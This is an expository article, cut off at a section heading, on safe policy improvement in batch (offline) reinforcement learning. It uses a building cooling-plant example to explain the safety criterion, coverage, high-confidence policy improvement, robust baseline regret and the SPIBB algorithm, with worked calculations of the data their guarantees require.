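# Safe policy improvement over a baseline in batch reinforcement learning: guarantees, Bellman completeness and degenerate solutions

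## The problem of improving on a baseline from logged data

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make a series of decisions, each of which earns some reward and changes the situation in which the next one is made. The program usually learns by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. In batch reinforcement learning, which most authors now call "offline", it must instead produce a decision rule from a fixed log of past decisions alone. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the usual reasons for this approach in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*: collecting new experience is expensive in robotics, education and health care, and dangerous in health care and driving.

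In most settings where batch reinforcement learning might be used, something already makes the decisions tolerably well. A hospital has a treatment protocol, for example, and a building has a controller. Anyone proposing a replacement therefore needs to know whether the new rule is worse than the current one, which is a narrower question than whether it is good. Safe policy improvement is the attempt to answer that question from logged data, with a guarantee, before anyone uses the new rule.

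### A cooling plant as a decision process

The cooling plant of a large office building might have a controller that reads the outdoor temperature, cooling load and water temperatures every fifteen minutes and sets the number of chillers to run. An engineer wrote its rules years ago, and the tenants do not complain. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers at DeepMind, Google and the manufacturer Trane, describes live experiments with learned controllers that saved about 9% and 13% of energy at two facilities, and lists learning from offline data among the difficulties. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14–21% from offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre.

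In the theory, the plant is a Markov decision process. The state s is the set of readings at a given moment, and the action a is the controller's setting. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) give the chance of each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. After each step, the controller receives a reward r, which we take to be 1 if the rooms stayed within their temperature limits at an acceptable energy cost, and 0 otherwise. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The engineer's rules are a policy, and so is any replacement a learning algorithm might produce.

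A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.95, a reward five hours (twenty steps) away counts about 36% as much as an immediate one, and a plant that received a reward of 1 at every step forever would have a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) = 20. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to such studies for clinicians, explains that a factor near 1 gives more weight to long-term outcomes such as mortality, while one near 0 gives more weight to quick physiological improvement.

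The expected return of a policy is the average discounted total that it earns from the start:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ], with actions drawn from π.

The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The state's value, V^π(s), is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions π would take in s. The difference Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) is the action's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it is to take a once in s and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

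### The log, the behaviour policy and the baseline

Batch data are a list of transitions (s, a, r, s′), one for each recorded step. The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the recorded actions. The new policy must perform at least as well as the baseline policy.

The baseline is often the same as the behaviour policy. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) defines the problem as improvement on the behaviour policy. But the two can differ. For example, the building's log might date from a commissioning period in which technicians tried settings at random, while the baseline is the engineer's controller that runs the plant today. The behaviour policy may also be unknown, as when a log mixes the choices of many operators, and an algorithm that needs its probabilities then has to estimate them from the data.

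Whether batch learning is safe can depend on which policy collected the data. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) tested plain batch learning on a small simulated task, using the same baseline but two sets of logs, one from the baseline and one from a policy that picked actions uniformly at random. Plain batch learning did badly on the baseline's logs, sometimes even when they were very large, but became safe with 100 trajectories from the random policy. The baseline's logs were worse to learn from, even though it was the better policy, because it rarely took some actions.

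### The criterion

Write π_b for the baseline and π for the policy that the algorithm returns. The algorithm achieves safe policy improvement if

Pr[ J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here ζ is the largest shortfall in return that the user will tolerate, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger shortfall. For the cooling plant, where returns range from 0 to 20, setting ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05 means that at most one log in twenty may lead to a policy whose return is more than 1 below that of the engineer's rules.

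"One log in twenty" assumes that the environment is fixed and the log is random. Laroche and colleagues start from a Bayesian version, which fixes the log and takes the probability over the environments that remain plausible given that log. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses an earlier form of the criterion that doesn't require a baseline. The user chooses any lower bound on performance, and the probability of returning a policy that performs below it is at most δ. Setting that bound to the baseline's return gives the criterion above with ζ = 0.

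The safe policy improvement criterion is weaker than the word "safe" suggests, because it does not require improvement. An algorithm that always returns the baseline satisfies it, and *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) points out that the slack ζ even allows the new policy to be somewhat worse. The criterion also doesn't require the new policy to be optimal or close to it. Experiments therefore need to measure both how often an algorithm does worse than the baseline and how often it does better. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) reports these as a mistake rate, the probability of returning a policy worse than the baseline, and an improvement rate, the probability of returning a strictly better one.

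The criterion also does not protect individual episodes, because J is an average. Suppose the baseline returns 8.5 every time, and a new policy returns 10 in 99 episodes out of 100 and −100 in the remaining one. The new policy's expected return is 8.9, so it passes with ζ = 0. The criterion excludes harmful actions only to the extent that the reward function penalises them, and if the baseline sometimes takes such actions, the new policy may take them too. Galesloot and colleagues criticise existing methods for assuming that the baseline is safe and putting no lower bound on the actual safety of the resulting policy. They add a separate "shield" that removes actions with too high a probability of leading to states marked as unsafe.

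### Why plain batch learning breaks it

The obvious way to use a log is to build a model of the environment from it and then find the best policy in the model. For an environment with few states, counting is enough. If N(s, a) is the number of times that action a occurs in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number of times that s′ followed, the most likely transition probability is

P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a),

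and the estimated reward is the average of the observed ones. Standard planning methods then compute the optimal policy of the model exactly. Laroche and colleagues call this procedure Basic RL. Its weakness is that a proportion based on two observations goes into the model on the same footing as one based on two thousand.

A simplified version of the cooling plant has one state, a hot afternoon that repeats at every step, and two actions, running two chillers or running one. The reward is 1 with probability 0.7 for two chillers and 0.5 for one. The engineer's controller runs two chillers 98% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.696 a step, and its return is 0.696 / 0.05 = 13.92. If the log holds 100 decisions, 98 with two chillers and 2 with one, the average reward for two chillers will be close to 0.7. But one chiller was tried only twice, and with probability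 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 both of its rewards are 1.

In that case, the estimated reward of running one chiller is 1.0. The model's optimal policy is to always run one chiller, which has a predicted return of 20 but a true return of 10.

| Policy | Return predicted by the model | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer's controller | about 14 | 13.92 |
| Always two chillers | about 14 | 14 |
| Always one chiller | 20 | 10 |

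Plain batch learning thus falls 3.92 below the baseline on 25% of such logs, whereas ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05 allow a shortfall of more than 1 on at most 5% of them. This loss is also much larger than 0.08, the most any policy could have gained over the baseline.

Each estimate in this example is unbiased, but taking the maximum favours estimates that are too high, which tend to be those based on the fewest observations. The problem gets worse with more states. With ten independent states like this one, the chance that at least one rare action looks perfect is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A longer log fixes the one-state case (10,000 decisions would include about 200 with one chiller), but in larger environments it also adds new state-action pairs with only one or two observations each. Laroche and colleagues found that even large logs from a grid of 25 states and 4 actions contained pairs seen only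 once or twice, and that the learned policies exploited what they call "chimaeras", advantages that existed only in the model.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a similar choice between actions to argue for ranking each action by the lower end of its confidence interval. For rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true mean within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the average of n observations, with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.14 for the 98 decisions with two chillers and 0.96 for the two decisions with one chiller. The lower ends are then about 0.56 and 0.04, which correctly ranks two chillers first. The SPIBB algorithm of Laroche and colleagues instead keeps the baseline's choices wherever the log has few observations. Both methods need data, and Engelen and colleagues observe that practitioners commonly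 set the threshold for "enough observations" by hand because the number the theory requires is too large to use.

### Large state spaces

Counting stops working when the state is a list of sensor readings, since the same list may never occur twice. The algorithm has to generalise from similar states, so it picks its estimate of the Q-function, often called the critic, from a function class F. This class could be all weighted sums of some chosen features, or all functions that a neural network of a given shape can represent. F satisfies realizability if it contains the true Q-function.

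One can avoid value functions by re-weighting the log, which means multiplying each recorded trajectory's return by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old, then averaging the results. But a trajectory's ratio is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can become very large. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state, two actions and a log from a policy that chooses between them at random. For a new policy that always takes the same action, the ratio is up to 2 at every step, and so up to 2²⁰, over a million, after twenty steps. The whole estimate then depends on a handful of trajectories. Q-functions avoid this problem because trajectories with different histories can still share states.

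To fit a Q-function, most methods rely on the Bellman backup. It takes a candidate function f and returns a new one:

(T^π f)(s, a) = E[ r + γ f(s′, π) ],

where f(s′, π) is the average of f over the actions that π would take in the next state. If a step earns 0.7 on average and f gives the next state 12, the backup is 0.7 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.1. The true Q^π is the only function that the backup leaves unchanged, and with exact calculation each application shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. With a function class there is a complication, because the backup of a function in F may lie outside F. Bellman completeness is the assumption that it never does.

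Backups also propagate errors. If the critic overestimates a state's value by 10, as the model did in the chiller example, then a state that always leads to it is overestimated by 9.5, and the state before that by about 9. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still describes the field's basic difficulty this way: a learned policy may select actions that are barely represented in the log, whose values must be extrapolated, and the backups propagate the error.

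### Coverage

How far a log can support judgements about a policy depends on whether it contains the states and actions that the policy would visit. Let d^π(s, a) be the share of discounted time that policy π spends on the pair (s, a), and μ(s, a) the share of the log that the pair makes up. The usual measure of coverage, also called the concentrability coefficient, is the largest ratio between the two:

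C_π = max over (s, a) of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a).

Smaller values of C_π are better. In the chiller log, the policy that always runs two chillers has C_π = 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The policy that always runs one has C_π = 1/0.02 = 50, and the ratio would be infinite if the log contained no decisions to run one chiller. Jiang and Xie show that, under Bellman completeness, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most on the order of √(C_π / n) for n recorded transitions, other things being equal. The one-chiller policy therefore needs about fifty times as much data as the two-chiller policy for the same bound.

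An algorithm that simply maximises estimated return needs good coverage of every policy it might choose, because it could pick any policy whose return is overestimated. Few logs provide such coverage. Pessimistic algorithms, which score a policy by the worst value consistent with the data, need much less. In Jiang and Xie's analysis, they compete with any single policy that the log covers well. When the baseline produced the log, it is the policy that the log covers best, with a coverage ratio of 1 if the log weights time steps as the return does. This makes safe policy improvement a reasonable goal, since a guarantee relative to the baseline can hold even when the data support no claim about the optimal policy.

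### The performance difference lemma

Many of the proofs start from an identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used to compare two policies. For a new policy π and a baseline π_b,

J(π) − J(π_b) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ Q^{π_b}(s, a) − V^{π_b}(s) ],

where the average runs over the states and actions that the new policy visits, in the proportions d^π. In words: the new policy's gain is the average advantage of its actions over the baseline's, taken where the new policy goes and scaled up to the whole horizon.

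To derive this, we add γV^{π_b}(s′) − V^{π_b}(s) to the reward at each step of a trajectory that follows the new policy π, discounted like the reward itself. The added terms cancel in pairs except for the first, −V^{π_b}(s₀), which averages to −J(π_b). The expected discounted sum of rewards and additions is therefore J(π) − J(π_b). Each step's reward plus its addition is, on average, the advantage of the action taken, so J(π) − J(π_b) equals the expected discounted sum of these advantages under π.

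In the chiller example, running one chiller once has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.696 = −0.196 relative to the engineer's controller, because the state afterwards is the same either way. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.05 gives −3.92, which matches the shortfall found earlier.

Kakade and Langford drew attention to a "measure mismatch" in the formula. The advantages belong to the old policy but the average runs over the new policy's states, and a batch algorithm has data from the behaviour policy's states instead. Small errors on the log can therefore become large ones in use, unless coverage keeps the ratio between the two distributions in check. Jiang and Xie give a general version that holds for any critic f in place of the true Q-function:

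J(π) − J(π_b) = 1/(1 − γ) × ( E_π[ f(s, π) − f(s, π_b) ] + E_π[ T^{π_b} f − f ] + E_{π_b}[ f − T^{π_b} f ] ),

with E_π and E_{π_b} as averages over d^π and over the baseline's own distribution. The first term is the gain that the critic predicts. The other two measure how far the critic is from satisfying its own backup, once where the new policy goes and once where the baseline goes. If the baseline produced the log, an algorithm can drive the last term down by fitting the data well. The middle term depends on places that the log may barely touch, and much of the theory of safe policy improvement consists of ways to control it.

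### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence that an algorithm meets or fails the criterion comes from proofs, constructed examples, repeated trials and benchmarks. A proof covers every environment that satisfies its assumptions, but it does not show that a particular cooling plant satisfies them. The guarantee is also useful only if ζ is small enough. If returns lie between 0 and 20, for example, every policy satisfies a guarantee with ζ = 25.

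A constructed example, like the two chillers, is an environment designed to make an algorithm fail. One such example is enough to refute a general claim or to show that a proof needs a particular assumption. It doesn't show how often the failure would occur elsewhere, because its designer chose the environment to produce that failure.

Repeated trials measure the failure rate directly. The experimenter fixes a simulated environment, generates many new logs, trains a policy on each and compares every policy with the baseline. Laroche and colleagues did this 100,000 times in their small environments and reported both the mean and the average over the worst 1% of runs, which can be very poor even when the mean is good. *Policy Learning with Abstention* used more than 2,000 repetitions to show that its method kept the rate of mistakes at or below 0.05. These results apply only to the environments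 tested, which are mostly small because simulating them must take little compute.

Benchmarks are standard tasks with standard logs, usually larger and closer to real control problems, on which many algorithms have published scores. They show whether a method works with neural networks and continuous actions. They are poor at detecting rare failures because training takes a lot of compute, so each score is often based on only a few runs. An algorithm that fell below the baseline a quarter of the time would have a 0.75⁵, or about 24%, chance of showing no failures in five runs. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 independent runs with no failures.

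## Proofs for environments with few states

In an environment with few states, a log can be reduced to a table of counts. How far to trust it depends on how much the observed proportions can differ from the true probabilities. Statistics provides precise bounds on this difference, and three papers published between 2015 and 2019 used such bounds to prove safe policy improvement. High-confidence policy improvement tests a finished policy against the baseline, robust baseline regret includes the baseline in the objective, and SPIBB limits where the new policy may differ from the baseline.

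### Testing a candidate on held-out data

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, high-confidence policy improvement, splits the logged trajectories into a training set, with one fifth of the data, and a test set, with the rest. It uses the training set to search for a single promising policy, the candidate. It uses the test set only to test the candidate, by computing a lower confidence bound on its return. If the bound reaches the level the user set, normally the baseline's return, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the baseline stays in use.

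The split is necessary because a search over policies favours those whose returns the data happen to overestimate. Suppose a test passes a bad policy with probability at most δ. An algorithm that ran this test on two policies and accepted whichever passed could accept a bad one with probability up to 2δ, and a real search covers far more policies. With held-out data, the algorithm runs one test, on a policy fixed beforehand. A policy whose return is below the user's level can then pass only if the lower bound exceeds the true return, which happens with probability at most δ.

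The test trajectories come from the behaviour policy, so the algorithm has to re-weight them, a technique known as importance sampling. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same whichever policy acts, so they cancel in the ratio. Writing β for the behaviour policy, the weight of a trajectory is

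w = π(a₀ | s₀)/β(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/β(a₁ | s₁) × …

Because of this cancellation, the method needs no model and no list of states. The estimate stays unbiased even if hidden wear in a compressor also affects what the cooling plant does next, as long as both policies act only on the readings in the log. The method does need the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and the plant must keep behaving as it did when the log was recorded.

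The weighted returns are mostly small, with an occasional very large value, and ordinary confidence intervals handle such data badly. Thomas and colleagues first rescale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then cap each weighted return at a constant c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true one. With n test trajectories, the candidate's return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

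m − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2v ln(2/δ) / n),

where m and v are the average and the sample variance of the capped values. For 800 trajectories with c = 5, m = 0.75, v = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.75 − 0.054 − 0.048, or about 0.65. The candidate would pass against a baseline that returns 0.6 and fail against one that returns 0.7.

This bound makes no false assumptions, but as a result it needs a lot of data. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, the algorithm never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but improved it with 900. Thomas and colleagues also offer two tighter bounds, one from Student's t-test and one from resampling the data. They call these versions "semi-safe" because each relies on an approximation that is reasonable for large logs but not strictly true.

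Even in the exact version, the user sets the level that the candidate must reach. In the experiments this was an estimate of the initial policy's return, and δ doesn't cover the error in that estimate. The guarantee also covers only one run of the algorithm. The original paper bounded the probability of at least one bad policy over k successive improvements by 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. For an operator who updates the plant's controller every month with δ = 0.05, the bound on the chance of at least one bad update in a year is therefore 0.6.

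### Why long horizons need so much data

The weight w averages 1, but its spread grows with the number of steps. In an environment with a single state, the average of w² over H steps is

( Σ_a π(a)² / β(a) )^H.

In Jiang and Xie's two-action example, the behaviour policy chooses uniformly at random and the candidate always takes the same action, so the sum is 1/0.5 = 2 and the average of w² is 2^H.

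The growth is much slower for a candidate that stays close to the behaviour policy. The engineer's controller in the cooling plant runs two chillers 98% of the time, so for the policy that always runs two, the sum is 1/0.98. The average of w² is then about 1.5 after 20 steps and 7.5 after 100. This growth is still exponential, but a log of ordinary size is large enough to handle it. For the policy that always runs one chiller, the sum is 50, and no log would be large enough.

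More refined estimators do not remove the problem. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, but Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) proved in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that its mean squared error can still be of order 2^H. They also proved that weighted importance sampling, which accepts some bias in return for lower variance, can need on the order of 2^H trajectories to reduce its error by a constant factor. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) showed in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, with a finite horizon, the per-decision estimator is not even guaranteed to have lower variance than plain importance sampling.

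The exponent shrinks if the problem has more structure. Guo and colleagues considered policies that choose among fixed routines of at least J steps each. If the old and new policies use the same routines, only the choices of routine enter the weight, and 2^H becomes 2^(H/J). Another approach is to estimate how often the new policy would be in each state at each step and weight by those frequencies instead of by whole histories. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) gives an error bound for this method that is polynomial in the horizon. But its proof assumes Markov states, which plain importance sampling does not require.

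### Robust baseline regret

If the states are Markov and few, an algorithm can estimate the transitions directly and avoid long products altogether. It then has to deal with errors in the model. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from the set of all models that the log leaves plausible. A model belongs to the set, Ξ, if for every state-action pair the absolute differences between its transition probabilities and the observed proportions add up to at most

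e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) × ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The true environment lies in Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ.

The factor 2^|S| is the number of groups of next states. The sum of absolute differences is twice the largest error in the probability of any such group, so the proof bounds the error for each group and each of the |S||A| pairs, then adds up the probabilities of failure. With 25 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, a pair with 100 visits has e = 0.71. For a pair with 12 visits or fewer, e is above 2, and the bound rules out nothing because the sum of absolute differences never exceeds 2.

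The algorithm then looks for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline:

max over π of min over M in Ξ of [ J(π; M) − J(π_b; M) ],

where J(π; M) is the return of π in model M. The baseline itself scores 0, so the maximum is never negative. Whenever the true environment lies in Ξ, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline, with no slack ζ.

Taking the difference within one model matters because comparing the new policy's worst return with the baseline's best can reject an improvement that is certain. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the new policy earns 1 and the baseline earns 0 in a well-understood state, after which both pass through an uncertain state worth either +10 or −10. The new policy earns 1 more in either model, but its worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the separate comparison rejects it. Scoring a policy by its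 worst advantage over the baseline, with both evaluated in the same model, is relative pessimism, while scoring it by its worst return is absolute pessimism.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy. But when the objective is the worst-case gain, there may be no optimal policy that is deterministic, as another example by Petrik and colleagues shows. The example has two plausible models and two actions in the state that matters.

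| Policy | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Worst gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the first action | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Always the second action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Each action half the time | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Each action improves on the baseline in one model and equals it in the other. Only a policy that mixes the two actions improves on the baseline in both models, so an algorithm restricted to deterministic policies would find no guaranteed improvement here.

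The objective is also hard to compute. Finding the worst model for a single policy is easy, because the choice of model can be treated as a decision problem and solved state by state. The worst difference, however, requires a single model in which the new policy does badly and the baseline does well. If both policies pass through a state, the transitions chosen there affect both returns, and the best choice depends on the choices made in other states. Petrik and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard by encoding logical formulas in it. The choice of transitions in certain states represents setting a variable to true or false, and a single model can give the new policy a return of −1 and the baseline a return of +1 only if these settings satisfy the whole formula. An algorithm that solved every case quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied,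 which no known algorithm does.

The problem is easier when the log determines the baseline's own transitions exactly. The baseline's return is then the same in every plausible model, so the objective reduces to maximising the new policy's worst-case return. Petrik and colleagues turned this into an approximate algorithm that assumes no error for the baseline's actions. They argue that the baseline usually produced the log, so its actions have the most data. But they had a deterministic baseline in mind. Laroche and colleagues point out that if the baseline gives every action some probability, the approximation assumes no error anywhere, which is the same as plain batch learning.

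### SPIBB: copying the baseline where data are thin

SPIBB, short for safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, starts from a more modest result by Petrik and colleagues. If e is the largest error over all state-action pairs, then the optimal policy of the estimated model falls short of the true optimum by at most 2V_max e / (1 − γ), where V_max is the largest possible absolute return. Setting this equal to ζ and solving for the count gives the requirement that Laroche and colleagues state as their Equation 6:

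N(s, a) ≥ N∧ = 8V_max² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln( 2|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ), for every pair (s, a).

The additional 2 in the logarithm accounts for errors in estimating the rewards, which Petrik and colleagues assumed were known. If every pair meets the requirement, plain batch learning is safe.

Logs almost never contain at least N∧ visits to every state-action pair, because a sensible baseline avoids some actions. SPIBB therefore applies the threshold to each pair separately. Pairs with fewer than N∧ visits form the bootstrapped set, and the new policy must give each of them exactly the baseline's probability. Among the remaining actions in each state, the new policy can move probability to the one with the highest estimated value under the model.

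Laroche and colleagues illustrate the rule with a state that has four actions, two of them in the bootstrapped set. The last column is for a variant of the algorithm.

| Action | Estimated Q-value | Baseline | In bootstrapped set? | SPIBB | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ | 2 | 0.4 | no | 0 | 0 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0.3 | no | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| a₄ | 4 | 0.2 | yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |

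SPIBB first copies the baseline's probabilities for the two rare actions, 0.1 for a₁ and 0.2 for a₄. The baseline gave the other two actions a total of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and SPIBB moves all of this to a₃, which has the higher estimate. The state's estimated value rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0. Plain batch learning would have put all the probability on a₄ and predicted 4.0, although the log has little data to support that estimate.

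The algorithm applies this step in every state, recomputes the Q-values of the resulting policy in the model, and repeats until nothing changes. Laroche and colleagues prove that the final policy has the highest return in the model among all policies that respect the constraint. The algorithm needs negligibly more computation than plain batch learning, which is a large practical advantage over robust baseline regret.

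In the chiller example, where the log has 98 decisions with two chillers and 2 with one, any threshold from 3 to 98 puts the single chiller in the bootstrapped set. SPIBB then returns the engineer's controller unchanged, even on the unlucky logs where plain batch learning loses 3.92. It also misses the available gain of 0.08. In general, SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two actions there have reached the threshold. If a deterministic baseline produced the log, no state has data on a second action, so SPIBB can never improve on the baseline.

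### The safety theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 of Laroche and colleagues says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy falls below the baseline by at most

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( (2 / N∧) × ln( 2|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − Ĵ(π) + Ĵ(π_b),

where Ĵ is the return in the estimated model. The logarithm belongs inside the square root. The proof in the paper's appendix has it there, and so does the restatement by Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*. With 25 states and 4 actions, leaving it outside would make the first term about five times too large.

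The last two terms add up to the negative of the improvement that the model predicts. The baseline satisfies the constraint, and SPIBB's policy is the best in the model among policies that satisfy it, so the predicted improvement is never negative and never increases ζ. If the predicted improvement is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement over the baseline.

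Estimates for rare pairs may be badly wrong, so the proof groups these pairs with the decisions that precede them. Each well-observed action becomes the start of a routine, which takes that action and then follows the baseline for as long as the baseline picks rare actions. The routine ends when the baseline would pick a well-observed action, and the policy then chooses again. In this rewritten environment, every choice is between routines that begin with a well-observed pair, and whatever happens on rare pairs is part of a routine's outcome.

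The rest is arithmetic. Let ε be the square root in the theorem.

1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated rewards and discounted transition probabilities of all these routines are within ε of the true ones, in the same sense as for Ξ.
2. An error of this size changes the value of each decision by at most 2εV_max, and the discounted number of decisions is at most 1/(1 − γ). The return of any permitted policy in the model therefore differs from its true return by at most 2εV_max / (1 − γ).
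3. This holds for SPIBB's policy and for the baseline, so the true difference between them is at least the predicted difference minus 4εV_max / (1 − γ).

The first step requires the baseline to have produced the log, because otherwise the recorded outcomes of a routine would not reflect what the baseline does on rare pairs. SPIBB also needs the baseline's probabilities to copy them, although later work estimates them from the log.

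### The variant that may drop rare actions

Copying the baseline exactly means keeping its mistakes. If the baseline takes a poor action 10% of the time and the log has too few examples of that action, SPIBB also takes it 10% of the time. Laroche and colleagues therefore tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely observed action but never raise it. The variant goes through the actions from the highest estimated value to the lowest. A rarely observed action gets at most its baseline probability, and the first well-observed action gets everything that remains. In the four-action state, a₄ gets 0.2, a₃ gets the remaining 0.8, and a₁ gets 0.

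The variant has no safety theorem. When it drops an action, it relies on an estimate from a state-action pair with too little data. It also changes the policy on rare pairs, so the policy no longer follows the baseline inside the routines used in the proof.

A fault in the cooling plant shows how the variant can do worse than the baseline. Suppose that carrying on in the faulty state earns a reward of 0.1 per step. A reset earns nothing on that step but has a 50% chance of restoring normal running, which is worth 14. The baseline resets the plant on 10% of steps, which makes the faulty state worth about 7.7. The log contains 27 steps of carrying on in this state and 3 resets. All three resets failed, which happens with probability 1/8. In the model, resetting therefore gives up 0.1 and never restores normal running. With a threshold of 5, the variant stops resetting, and the value of the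 state falls to 0.1/0.05 = 2. SPIBB keeps resetting on 10% of steps, so the value stays at about 7.7.

This kind of bad luck can only happen when a rare action matters a great deal. In the chiller example, the variant does better than SPIBB because it drops the single chiller on about 75% of logs, for a gain of 0.08, and otherwise leaves the controller unchanged. In most of the trials by Laroche and colleagues, the variant was also safer and achieved higher returns than the version with the proof.

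### How many visits the guarantee requires

Consider an environment with 25 states, 4 actions and returns of at most 1, the size of the grid on which Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB. Let γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The first factor of Equation 6 is

8 × 1² / (0.1² × 0.05²) = 320,000,

and the logarithm is ln(2 × 25 × 4 × 2²⁵ / 0.05) = 25.6. Their product is about 8.2 million visits to every state-action pair. There are 100 pairs, so even a log that visits them all equally often needs 820 million decisions. A plant that makes one decision every fifteen minutes would take more than 23,000 years to record them.

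Demanding more confidence raises the count only slightly, by 9% when δ falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The tolerance and the horizon matter far more, since halving ζ or 1 − γ multiplies the count by four. If rewards arrive at every step, V_max also grows with the horizon, so halving 1 − γ multiplies the count by sixteen for the same ζ. About two thirds of the logarithm comes from the factor 2^|S|, which allows every state to follow every other, although this is possible in few real environments.

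With 8.2 million visits to every state-action pair, plain batch learning comes within ζ of the optimal policy, which is more than safe policy improvement requires. SPIBB doesn't require a minimum number of visits to every pair, but its theorem sets a higher minimum for the pairs where one applies. Wienhöft and colleagues calculate that the constant rises from 8 to 32 if one ignores the predicted improvement, which means 32.8 million visits in this example. Laroche and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that a factor of two in their error bound is unnecessary. Removing it would bring the constant back to 8.

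*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) raises another objection to the theorem, which is that the bound grows with the total number of states and actions, even if only a few state-action pairs have enough data for the policy to change. A building with a thousand possible states would need a higher threshold than one with twenty-five, even if both new controllers differed from their baselines in the same three states.

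### What the guarantee means at practical thresholds

In practice, SPIBB's threshold, N∧, is set far below the millions. Laroche and colleagues used values from 5 to 100 on the grid, and Wienhöft and colleagues also treat N∧ as a setting to tune. The theorem still holds at these values. The table gives the shortfall it allows in the 25-state example, before subtracting any predicted improvement.

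| Threshold N∧ | Error ε | Allowed shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 | 256 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 128 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 57 |
| 328,000 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| 32.8 million | 0.00125 | 0.1 |

Returns in this environment lie between 0 and 1, so every policy meets the guarantee at thresholds up to 100. This remains true after subtracting the predicted improvement, which is at most 1. On the grid, the baseline's return is 0.4, so no policy can fall short of it by more than 0.4. The first term drops below 0.4 only when the threshold exceeds about 2 million.

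At a threshold of 20, the theorem guarantees nothing about the policy's return. The new policy still copies the baseline wherever the log has fewer than 20 visits, so it cannot shift toward an action just because it looked perfect in two trials. This removes the most obvious cause of failure in plain batch learning, which is a good reason to expect fewer bad policies, but we can't tell from it how many fewer. The algorithm can also still favor a bad action that got lucky in 25 visits.

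The exact version of high-confidence policy improvement computes the bound from the logged data and withholds the candidate policy if the bound is too low, so a user with too little data gets no new policy. SPIBB with a threshold of 20, by contrast, returns a policy whatever the value of the theorem's ζ. The user can calculate ζ afterwards from the formula, but it will nearly always be too large to be informative, so the user has to judge the risk from trials in which the true returns are known.

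## Corrections and tighter bounds for environments with few states

Later authors tried to relax SPIBB's threshold, work without a known baseline or use less data. One attempt relied on an assumption that almost never holds, and the others make different assumptions.

### A budget for change

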